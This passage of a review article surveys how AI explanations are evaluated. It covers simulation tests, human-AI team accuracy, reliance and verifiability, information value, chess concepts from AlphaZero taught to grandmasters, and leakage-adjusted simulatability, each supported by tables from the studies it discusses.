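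The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested the overload explanation more directly. Everyone had the two-fact model, and nobody guessed its output, which removed that source of anchoring. The researchers added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in only 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a warning beside the odd apartments that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, with a request to take this into account.

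| Apartment and model's price | Warning | Average estimate, weights visible | Average estimate, weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, $1.5m | no | $1.43m | $1.32m |
| 726 square feet, $1.5m | yes | $1.27m | $1.27m |
| 350 square feet, $1.1m | no | $1.03m | $0.92m |
| 350 square feet, $1.1m | yes | $0.89m | $0.84m |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices than people who didn't, by about $110,000 on each apartment (p < 0.001). Anchoring on their own guesses can't explain this, because they hadn't made any. With the warning, showing the weights made no significant difference on either apartment.

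Overload is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody tracked where participants looked or asked what they were thinking, and the harmful formula contained only three numbers. A person who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 may instead assume the total was calculated properly and stop questioning it. A warning would help with that too. Under either explanation, the remedy is to draw people's attention to the particular case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual inputs, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them.

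### Predicting the AI's answer or giving one's own

In the apartment experiments, the same people simulated the model and then used it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) gave these tasks to different people and asked whether the results for simulating a model would also hold for using it.

Both groups saw 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 18 plates and wrongly for six. Each participant saw two kinds of explanation from the AI. One showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

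In the simulation task, 183 people learned the plate's true fat content, saw an explanation and predicted the AI's answer. They were right 64 per cent of the time, whether the explanation used example plates or ingredients. When the explanation contained a mistake, their scores fell to 40 per cent with example plates and 41 per cent with ingredients. Judged by these results alone, the two kinds of explanation would seem equally good.

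In the decision task, 102 people had to judge the fat content for themselves.

| Help available | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None (18 people) | 46% |
| AI's answer, no explanation (19 people) | 68% |
| AI's answer with explanations (65 people) | 74% |

When the AI was right, the kind of explanation made no significant difference. When it was wrong, people made the correct decision 63 per cent of the time with example plates and 48 per cent with ingredients (p = 0.01). In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a person could discover the error by comparing the plate with pictures of the four examples.

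The two explanations tied in the simulation task, which therefore missed a difference of 15 percentage points in how often people overcame the AI's errors. In the simulation task, most participants trusted and preferred the AI that gave example plates. In the decision task, most trusted and preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though they were worse at resisting its errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

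The researchers think the two tasks gave different results because they require different amounts of effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but when making a decision they can skip the explanation and accept the answer. A laboratory study in which eleven people thought aloud during the decision task provides some support. Eight of them preferred the example plates, as people in the simulation task had, perhaps because talking about the explanations forced them to pay attention. If this is right, a simulation test measures what people can get from an explanation when they have to use it, which may be much more than they get from it at work.

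The comparison has a weakness, because the two tasks differed in more than the question asked. People in the simulation task knew the true fat content but didn't see the AI's answer, and the decision task reversed this. The AI was right on three plates in four, so people in the simulation task could have matched its answers 75 per cent of the time by ignoring the explanations and always giving the true answer, which makes their 64 per cent look poor.

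In the decision task, people who saw explanations were more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answer, but their accuracy of 74 per cent was no higher than that of the AI alone. Later researchers used the combined accuracy of person and AI as a measure in its own right.

### Placebo explanations

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, studied another practical use of explanations, choosing the better of two models. They asked whether the apartment results would hold in a similar task, and whether ease of simulation is a suitable proxy for interpretability.

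Their 796 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, compared pairs of models that predicted the nightly price of Airbnb listings. The researchers trained one model in each pair on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. They tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was the right choice. For each of ten pairs, participants saw the two models' predictions for one listing, how far off each prediction was, and a bar chart of the facts that most affected each model's predictions.

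Each participant saw one of four kinds of chart. Two showed the weights of simple linear models, fitted by ridge and lasso. A third used SHAP, a method that gives each fact a share of the credit for a complex model's prediction. The fourth was a placebo whose bars had random lengths. Some participants saw models built on 19 numerical facts, and others saw models with eight more facts, several of them categories such as room type.

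The table gives the share of right choices for each kind of chart.

| Facts the models used | SHAP | Lasso | Ridge | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 52.6% | 54.1% | 55.1% | 49.5% |
| 27 | 69.5% | 54.3% | 46.7% | 60.2% |
| Both versions together | 61.6% | 54.2% | 50.9% | 54.8% |

People shown the placebo's random bars did as well as those shown lasso, so lasso's score of 54 per cent is not evidence of a benefit. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with a useless chart picked the model with the smaller error on the listing they were shown, although the instructions had warned against this. That strategy would be right for five of the ten listings in one version and six of the ten in the other, which is very close to the placebo scores.

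The ridge model's weights are about as simple as an explanation can be, but when there were 27 facts, people made worse choices with those weights than with random bars. The number of facts on the chart, which varied from one to 19, had no clear effect on whether people chose correctly.

These results count less against simulation than they appear to, because nobody in the study simulated a model. Dinu and colleagues relied on the finding that people can more easily simulate a model that uses fewer facts. But when a chart shows only its top three bars, the model still uses the other facts, and hiding them makes its prediction harder to work out.

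The comparisons also differed in difficulty. With 19 facts, the two ridge models were almost equally accurate on New York listings (0.448 and 0.440), so there was little difference to detect. With 27 facts, the models that SHAP explained differed widely in accuracy (0.648 and 0.286), which may account for much of SHAP's lead. The ridge result with 27 facts is harder to dismiss because the accuracy of those models also differed substantially (0.606 and 0.463).

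### How far the results reach

Nearly all the participants in these studies were lay people doing short online tasks for a few dollars. Participants in the apartment experiments received a fixed payment of between $1.00 and $2.50, so a careless estimate didn't reduce their pay. A professional valuer with her own money at stake might have noticed the third bathroom whatever the screen showed. The models were linear, except for those explained by the SHAP charts and an AI whose answers the researchers had made up.

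The evidence on catching errors is especially limited. The four apartment experiments used only three unusual apartments in total, two of them invented, and the model overpriced all three for the same reason. Anyone inclined to give low estimates would have seemed good at spotting its mistakes. People with the two-fact model also knew six facts about each apartment that the model did not use, which may have given them reasons to distrust it that other users wouldn't have.

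These limits matter most to the claim that visible formulas generally do harm. They matter less for refuting the claim that good simulation is enough for good use, because that takes only one sound counterexample, and the first two apartment experiments supply one. People who saw the short formula predicted the model much better than anyone else but priced ordinary apartments no better. The results don't rule out that simulation and good decisions tend to go together among experts, or when people have time to study a model. They also don't undermine simulation as a measure of how well people predict a model, which is all that Doshi-Velez and Kim designed it to be.

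Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a readable formula to find errors themselves, so these experiments do not show that such a formula is useless for that purpose. The researchers could see that the model would add $350,000 for a bathroom in an apartment of any size, and they invented apartments that would make it fail. Half of the participants who had a model could see the same number, but they were asked to estimate prices, not to look for a case in which the formula would go wrong.

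## 2019 to 2026, scoring explanations by decisions and learning

The apartment experiments showed that people can predict a model's output without using the model well, so a high simulation score doesn't guarantee that they reach correct answers. Other researchers have proposed measures that count correctness directly, but they disagree about whether correctness should have its own score.

### Separate scores or a single one

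Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, use three separate criteria to evaluate interpretable machine learning, which they define as the use of models to extract relevant knowledge about relationships in data. A model that has learned the relationships badly has lower predictive accuracy, and an interpretation that misrepresents what the model learned lowers what they call descriptive accuracy. An interpretation meets the third criterion, relevancy, if it gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A new method counts as an improvement if it raises at least one of the three without unduly harming the others.

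In this scheme, simulatability is a way to get high descriptive accuracy, because a person who can run the whole model is reading the model itself, not an approximation. Murdoch and colleagues call simulatability a very strong constraint and give the example of a list of seven if-then statements that predicts whether a patient with an irregular heartbeat will have a stroke within a year. Its designers used data from 12,586 patients, and its accuracy was competitive with that of other models. The loan model that is right about 60 applicants in 100 would do well on descriptive accuracy and badly on predictive accuracy, so checking both would reveal its flaw.

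Descriptive accuracy has no agreed formula, and Murdoch and colleagues say it is generally very hard to measure. They suggest generating artificial data from a known process, training a model until it is almost always right, and checking whether the interpretation recovers the process. Like Slack and colleagues' study, this test works only when the model is right, so it can't show how well an interpretation describes a model that has learned something false.

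A single combined score would be easier to use because it ranks all models, but someone has to choose the weights. The poor loan model had an accuracy of 0.60 and an agreement of 0.98, and the good one had 0.95 and 0.70. With equal weights, the good model scores higher, 0.83 to 0.79. With three-quarters of the weight on agreement, the poor model scores higher, 0.89 to 0.76. Dhurandhar and colleagues' δ needs no weights because it counts only the learner's error.

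Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, make accuracy an entry requirement and then rank models by how quickly people can simulate them. Formally, they look for the model M that maximises

p(X|M) × p(M),

where X is the data. The first factor depends on the model's accuracy and stays at its maximum for every model above a chosen threshold. The second is proportional to the average, over many cases, of a human-interpretability score. If people take *t* seconds on average to predict the model's output for a case, and the researchers cap the time at *T* seconds, the score for that case is *T* − *t*, or zero if *t* is larger than *T*.

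They trained 500 decision trees on each of two datasets and kept those that were at least 95 per cent accurate at telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, or at least 80 per cent accurate at telling from census data who earned more than $50,000 a year. An algorithm then picked ten trees, one at a time, for people to simulate, using the times recorded so far to guess which tree people would simulate fastest. Nine machine learning researchers simulated the mushroom trees and seven simulated the census trees.

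Participants' times fell as the search went on, and a separate check on one person suggested that practice saved only about two seconds. With so few people, none of the differences was statistically significant. The search settled on mushroom trees with few questions and short paths, but on census trees that used few different facts. A designer who had only minimised the number of questions might therefore have chosen the wrong census tree.

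This procedure would exclude the 60-per-cent loan model before people tested it. Above the accuracy threshold, though, extra accuracy makes no difference. If the bank sets the threshold at 80 per cent, a model that is right 81 times in 100 and takes 20 seconds to follow beats one that is right 95 times and takes 25. The score also measures how quickly people predict the model's output, not whether they are correct, so careless guessing would improve it. That probably had little effect here, because all the participants' accuracies were above 85 per cent.

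### Person and AI against the better of the two

Nobody in that search had to decide anything. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues measured the accuracy of the decisions people made with an AI's help, and compared it with a demanding standard:

gain = team's accuracy − the higher of the person's accuracy alone and the AI's accuracy alone.

A team with a positive gain has complementary performance. Bansal and colleagues chose this standard because many earlier studies had compared the team only with the unaided person. In one such study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time on their own and 74.6 per cent with an AI that provided explanations. The AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. By this standard, the loan officer who copies the 95-per-cent model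 has a gain of zero.

The researchers used tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, to give people a fair chance of beating the AI. Their studies had 1,626 participants. In one task, participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews was mostly positive or negative. The researchers paid a bonus to those who were right more than 90 per cent of the time, a score nobody could reach just by following the AI.

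| Who judged the beer reviews | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| People who also saw the words that most influenced the answer | 88% |

The gain was five percentage points without the explanation and four with it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Explanations also did not significantly improve results on book reviews or on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They mostly made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which helped when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

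This is a problem for using team accuracy to measure interpretability. The people who judged beer reviews beat the AI with the help of a single percentage, which didn't show how the AI had read the review. Team accuracy measures how well a person and a machine work together, which they can do well without the person understanding the machine. An explanation's contribution is only the difference in accuracy between a team that has it and an otherwise identical team that doesn't.

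### Accepting right answers and recovering from wrong ones

Team accuracy has two parts. Let *g* be the share of the AI's right answers that the person accepts, and let *r* be the share of its wrong answers for which she finds the right one herself. If the AI's accuracy is *a*, then

team accuracy = *a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × *r*.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates. In one trial, 80 people in four equal groups each answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was right about exactly six.

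| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations were the only kind of help that raised people's accuracy above the AI's own 60 per cent, and they improved both rates. This is one of the better results for explanations in the literature, but no group answered the questions without AI, so the trial can't show that the team beat people working alone. Unaided people scored 67 per cent on the LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' pilot study. Cohen and colleagues also print the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.

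The benefit disappeared in another trial, in which 100 people solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. They got 24.6 per cent right without help and between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent with AI, but no form of extra information did significantly better than showing just the AI's answer. People who saw a language model's explanations recovered from only 16.2 per cent of its mistakes. In a smaller study with similar puzzles, 27 people saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 49.8 to 48.8 per cent.

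Simulation scores also depend on the task. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, found that faithfulness mattered for forward simulation, but that robustness mattered more for counterfactual simulation. A bank that used one of these tests to choose explanations might therefore choose badly for the other task, and it would not learn from either test which explanations help its officers make good loans.

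Beating the AI also gets much harder as the AI improves. From the formula, the team does better than the AI alone only if

*r* > *a* × (1 − *g*) / (1 − *a*).

Suppose a person accepts 90 per cent of an AI's right answers. If the AI is right 60 per cent of the time, she has to correct more than 15 per cent of its mistakes to be more accurate than the AI alone. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, she can't be more accurate even if she corrects every mistake, because she rejects more right answers than there are mistakes to correct. She may understand the model very well and still show no gain.

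People who follow a strong model do comparatively well. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether tutors had praised their students appropriately, with help from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Most human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone. Novices tended to trust the AI's suggestions, which raised their overall accuracy but made them rely on it too much when it was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations increased reliance on the AI without improving average accuracy, and that fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive.

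Cohen and colleagues found a mechanical rule that was more accurate than their participants. It used the AI's answer to a puzzle whenever the gap between the AI's two highest probabilities was large enough, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Applying the rule afterwards to the group that had seen the probabilities raised accuracy from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent without changing anyone's understanding of the AI. The share of the AI's right answers accepted rose from 75.8 to 95.0 per cent, though the rule recovered from slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes than the people had.

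Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to judging reliance by the outcome of each case. If an AI predicts default for two identical loan applications, one borrower may default while the other repays. By the usual definition, a loan officer who follows the AI both times relied on it appropriately in the first case and too much in the second, although she had no way to tell the cases apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether she followed the judgment, her own or the AI's, that she could expect to be more accurate. This standard is fairer to her, but it requires estimating how accurate she and the AI would each be on cases of that kind, and a poor estimate can lower their combined accuracy.

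They also show that two people can both rely on an AI perfectly and still get very different results. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 classes. Working alone, Avery is right 80 per cent of the time and Blake 50 per cent. Their AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, but both can always tell when it is right. Each accepts its right answers and solves the rest unaided, so Avery's accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 per cent, and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55 per cent. Cohen and colleagues' recovery rate does reflect this difference, because it counts the rejection of a wrong AI answer only if the person then finds the right one.

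### Checking the answer without understanding the model

Avery and Blake know nothing about how their AI works. Fok and Weld argue that people who want help with a single decision rarely need to know this, and that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets someone verify the AI's answer.

Their main example is a maze. An AI outputs the claim that a route to the exit exists, and a person could confirm this only by solving the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can check it in a few seconds by following it. The drawing needn't reflect how the AI found the route, because it would be just as useful if another program had added it afterwards. The printed weights of a large linear model describe exactly how it reached its output, but they don't show whether the output is right. On this argument, a person's ability to reproduce a model has little to do with whether its explanations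 improve her decisions.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. They judged that it did in five, and in all five the person and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 teams, 21 did not. The remaining three did, but so did teams that saw only the AI's answers and confidence. However, the results were already published when Fok and Weld classified the explanations, and some of their judgments could have gone the other way. They judged that expert-written explanations of LSAT answers did not allow verification. If that is right, the AI-written explanations that helped Cohen and colleagues' participants must have been easier to check than an expert's, and nobody has tested whether they were.

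Many tasks don't permit verification. A drawn route that runs through a wall doesn't prove that no other route exists. One route also can't show which of three exits is nearest, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to each. No explanation can prove that a borrower will repay, because repayment depends on future events and partly on chance. A loan officer who spots a bad reason for a refusal still has to decide for herself whether to lend, since the refusal may be correct anyway.

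### What the information is worth

A trial that finds no benefit from an explanation does not show whether any benefit was possible. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) address this by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would do with different information. This decision-maker knows how often each piece of information occurs with each outcome and always chooses the action with the highest expected payoff.

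They use the example of a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient is worth 0, and doing nothing is worth 0.5. Suppose 40 per cent of patients have the disease. Without information about individuals, the ideal doctor does nothing and averages 0.5, since biopsies for everyone would average 0.4. If X-rays divide the patients into two equal groups, with disease rates of 70 and 10 per cent, she performs biopsies only on the first group, and her average rises to (0.7 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.6.

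Guo and colleagues define three values:

- The theoretic value is the ideal decision-maker's score with all the facts about each case, minus her score with none. Here it is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.
- The human-complementary value is her score with all the facts, minus her score when she sees only what unaided people decided. If their decisions alone would bring her to 0.57, the facts can add at most 0.03 to what people already use.
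- The behavioural value is the average score of real people who receive the explanation, minus the average score of people who don't.

Using real hospital records and chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues estimated a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without information. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, but they inferred the doctors' decisions from written reports with a rule-based program, and the figure reflects that method more than the doctors' behavior. Taken literally, it would mean that doctors had used very little of the information in the records.

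An explanation adds nothing for the ideal decision-maker, because it is computed from the input and the model's output, and she has already extracted all the information in both. Explanations can therefore help only people who fall short of that ideal, by pointing them to something they had overlooked. For the same reason, the theoretic value is identical for every explanation of a given task. Researchers can use it to judge whether the task is worth studying before they recruit participants.

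Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies this way. On Bansal and colleagues' reviews, the explanations offered people almost no information that their own decisions didn't already contain, and the behavioural values ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. On fake hotel reviews, which people judge poorly, highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (uncertainty range 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10). Because these ranges overlap, much of the benefit may have come from something other than the explanations' content, perhaps from greater trust in an AI that was much better at the task than people were. A researcher who measured the behavioural value without the random-word comparison would have attributed all 10 points to the explanation.

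The approach also gives a reason to doubt that explanations help only by letting people verify answers. Guo and colleagues point out that a warning that the model is unreliable can be useful even though it doesn't verify any answer, because it prompts people to use their own knowledge. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) suggests designing explanations to draw attention to facts that the AI has used but people have not. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) recommends valuing information by what it reveals about the true state of the world as well as about the AI's prediction.

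All this requires a definable true state and a payoff for each result, and the conclusions depend heavily on the payoffs. If doing nothing is worth 0.8 instead of 0.5, the ideal doctor in the example never performs a biopsy, so the X-rays are worth nothing to her. The disease state is also unknown for every patient who doesn't have a biopsy, much as a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

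However, the true state can be a fact about the model. In a task set by Guo and colleagues, the decision-maker uses descriptions of the patterns active inside a network to tell whether its training data included toxic comments. Explanations that showed five patterns raised accuracy by four percentage points, though a language model stood in for the human. For the mortgage broker, the relevant state is the bank's decision on her client, so she would score the same on a decision measure and a simulation test.

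### What four grandmasters learned

Studies that measure decisions test people while they have the AI's help, whereas studies of learning test them without it, after they have studied what the model learned. The most ambitious study of learning is *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play better than any person, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who were already among the best players in the world.

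They describe the method in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the published version. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it had rejected, and recorded the network's internal activity at each position as a list of numbers. They then searched for a direction *v* in that activity, made up of as few non-zero numbers as possible, such that

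*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activity along the preferred continuation and *z*⁻ the activity along a rejected one. The idea is that *v* represents something AlphaZero was trying to increase. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI learn to play such positions, and if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

The grandmasters received each concept as a set of puzzles, not as a verbal rule. In one position, most players would attack the opponent's king with a rook, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. The grandmasters first tried some puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's moves in others, and finally tried new ones.

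| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the tests contained very few puzzles. Each player saw between 36 and 48 puzzles across the three stages, and the percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player improved by one puzzle, and the group went from 13 right out of 52 to 24. The study also had no comparison group. Michie's criterion would require one whose players studied the same number of positions without the selected concepts, since grandmasters might learn a good deal from any set of strong moves.

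In this study, the "correct" move is the one AlphaZero chose. The best move in a difficult chess position is often unknown, so the researchers used the moves of the strongest player available as the answer key. In the terms of the loan example, the scores measure agreement, *s*, and they measure the players' own accuracy, *h*, only to the extent that AlphaZero's moves are right. Players lost a mark for finding a different but equally good move, and would have gained one for reproducing a mistake of AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's record makes its moves a reasonable substitute for the best moves, but the evidence that they are accurate comes from that record, not from the test scores. If the teacher had been a weak chess program, the same test could have shown the same rise in scores while the grandmasters got worse at chess.

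## 2020 to 2026, how the correct answer distorts simulation scores

In any simulation test, someone who can do the task can predict an accurate model just by doing it. A grandmaster who finds the best move unaided, for example, also matches AlphaZero and earns a mark without having learned anything about the model. Scores therefore depend on how often the model is right, even though the scoring doesn't check whether its answers are correct. The usual objection to these tests is that they leave out this check.

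Take the loan model that is right about 95 of 100 applicants. An officer who always knows who would repay will match 95 of its outputs, even if she has never heard of the model. Most officers know less than that. Suppose her own answers are right for a share *g* of applicants, and she does equally well on the applicants the model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. She matches the model when both are right or both are wrong, so

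*s* = *a* × *g* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *g*).

If *g* = 0.75, her agreement is 0.725. Suppose the explanation she receives is a good lesson in lending that contains nothing about this model. If the lesson raises *g* to 0.95, her agreement rises to 0.905, so the explanation shows a gain of 18 percentage points in a before-and-after test. The officer who already knew every answer could gain only five points by learning everything about the model, because only five of its outputs differ from her own answers.

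*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with a calculus example. If a model usually solves calculus problems correctly, a general calculus lesson would help people predict the model's answers, even if the lesson's writer knew nothing about the model.

This distortion matters to anyone who treats a high simulation score as evidence that a person understands the model, or that an explanation describes it. It doesn't matter to the mortgage broker, because she only wants to predict the bank's decision, whether she does so by knowing about lending or by knowing the model.

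### Testing on cases the model got wrong

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, removed this advantage by choosing test cases so that the model was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. On such a set *a* = 0.5, and the formula gives *s* = 0.5 whatever *g* is. An expert on the task who knows nothing about the model therefore does no better than chance.

The researchers tested explanations of two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, with about 81 per cent accuracy. The other used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with about 83 per cent accuracy. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Ten of them came back for a second test with different data and a different kind of explanation. After excluding three people,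 the researchers had 2,166 responses from 39 tests.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the correct answers and the network's outputs, then predicted the network's outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. They never saw explanations of the new cases. Some earlier studies had shown people explanations of the cases they had to predict, which makes the test trivial for any method whose explanations include the model's output.

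In the counterfactual test, students saw a case, its correct answer, the network's output and an altered version of the case. They predicted the network's output for the altered version, first without explanations and then with explanations of the original outputs. The alterations changed the output half the time, so students could not score well by repeating the original output either.

The table shows how much each kind of explanation changed students' agreement with the network, in percentage points. The first two columns of figures and the last two group the same responses differently.

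| Method | What the student sees | Census | Reviews | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights of a simple model fitted around one case | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that makes the same output very likely | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | Step-by-step edits that reverse the output | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
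| Composite | A combination of all four | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |
| *Agreement before explanations* | | *70.7%* | *62.7%* | *69.7%* | *63.1%* |

Only two of these 20 changes are statistically significant, LIME's on census data (p = 0.014) and Prototype's in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). If none of the methods worked, about one of the 20 would be significant by chance, so even these two need confirmation. The margins of error are around ten points either way, so some of the other methods may help more than the table suggests.

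Two examples help show why explanations succeed or fail. The network had classed one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME had listed as the words that counted in the review's favour. With LIME or Prototype explanations, five of six responses correctly predicted that the output would stay positive, up from three of six. In another review, the alteration changed "bittersweet" to "teary" and reversed the output. Anchor's rule required only the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied. LIME had given the altered words tiny weights, which suggested that changing them would make no difference. Only seven of 13 responses were right. Both explanations described the original output but lacked the information readers needed to predict the new one.

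Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They gave the composite explanations some of the highest ratings, although those explanations raised agreement on census data by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the output correctly. For reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction. A modest link is therefore possible, but a researcher with only the ratings would have learned very little about which explanations helped students predict outputs.

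### Explanations that give the answer away

Showing test cases without explanations works when people are supposed to learn a general pattern, but not when a written explanation covers a single answer, because it is useful only alongside the case it explains. Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant and produces the sentence "The application fails because the income is too low". Anyone who reads this can predict the refusal, even if the model actually used the applicant's postcode. This problem is called label leakage: the explanation reveals the output without describing how the model reached it.

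In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) devised a score that allows for it. They trained T5, a small language model, as a simulator to predict another model's outputs. For each case, it made three predictions: one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone and one from both. Calculating the score takes three steps.

1. Give the case +1 if the simulator is right with both but wrong with the input alone, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 otherwise. This removes the credit for outputs that the simulator could have guessed anyway.
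2. Put the case in the leaking group if the explanation alone was enough to predict the output, and in the non-leaking group if it wasn't.
3. Average the scores within each group, then take the plain average of the two results, however many cases each group contains.

With LAS₁ for the leaking group's average and LAS₀ for the other's, leakage-adjusted simulatability is

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

Suppose 90 of 100 loan explanations leak the decision.

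| Group | Cases | Right from input alone | Right from both | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 60 | 90 | +0.33 |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 7 | 4 | −0.30 |

Overall, the simulator's correct predictions rise from 67 to 94, an apparent gain of 27 percentage points. The adjusted score is (0.33 − 0.30) / 2, or about 2 points, because explanations that don't state the answer make the simulator less accurate.

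The researchers applied this to multiple-choice common-sense questions and to SNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared explanations written by people with those from four arrangements of language models. The table shows the simulator's agreement when it was given both the input and the explanation. For the explanations written by people, the simulator was predicting the answers that people had given.

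| Source of the explanations | Common sense, agreement | Common sense, LAS | SNLI, agreement | SNLI, LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| One model, explaining without reference to its answer | 81.1% | −7.1 | 93.7% | −15.8 |
| One model, explaining the answer it gave | 92.3% | −1.3 | 100.0% | 4.3 |
| One model explains, a second then answers | 82.2% | 3.8 | 93.9% | 0.6 |
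| One model explains every option, a second then chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 | 99.8% | 6.7 |

On the common-sense questions, the explanations that led to the highest agreement had a negative adjusted score. A test that reported only agreement would have ranked them above the explanations written by people.

A leaking explanation isn't necessarily a bad one, as Hase and colleagues say, but high rates of leakage expose a weakness in the score. By T5's estimate, people's explanations leaked about 85 per cent of the time on the common-sense questions and 97 per cent on SNLI. The 3 per cent of human explanations on SNLI that didn't leak therefore determine half of the result. The non-leaking group also mixes different kinds of explanation, since it includes every one from which T5 guessed wrongly. For example, one person chose "economic boom" as the answer to a question about when people buy more products,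 but gave "being able to use", another of the options, as the explanation. That explanation went into the non-leaking group with a score of −1, although its problem was that it pointed to the wrong answer.

The researchers also collected 902 ratings of explanations from online workers. The ratings did not follow the adjusted score. The best predictor of a rating was whether T5 could work out the answer from the explanation alone, so the workers may have rated explanations higher for stating the answer.

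### Language models that already know the task

T5 needed training before it could act as a simulator, but later language models can do so from written instructions. This makes it possible to run tests on a scale that would be too expensive with people. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran more than 23,000 tests with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

They used these tests to compare concept-based explanations. These methods break a network's internal activity into recurring patterns, called concepts, and describe each one, for example by the words that activate it most. The simulator read a description of the task, such as naming a person's profession from a short biography, and in some versions a list of the concepts that mattered for each profession. It then usually saw 20 texts with the network's outputs and predicted the outputs for 20 new texts, which came without explanations.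 As in Hase and Bansal's study, the network was wrong on half of the texts.

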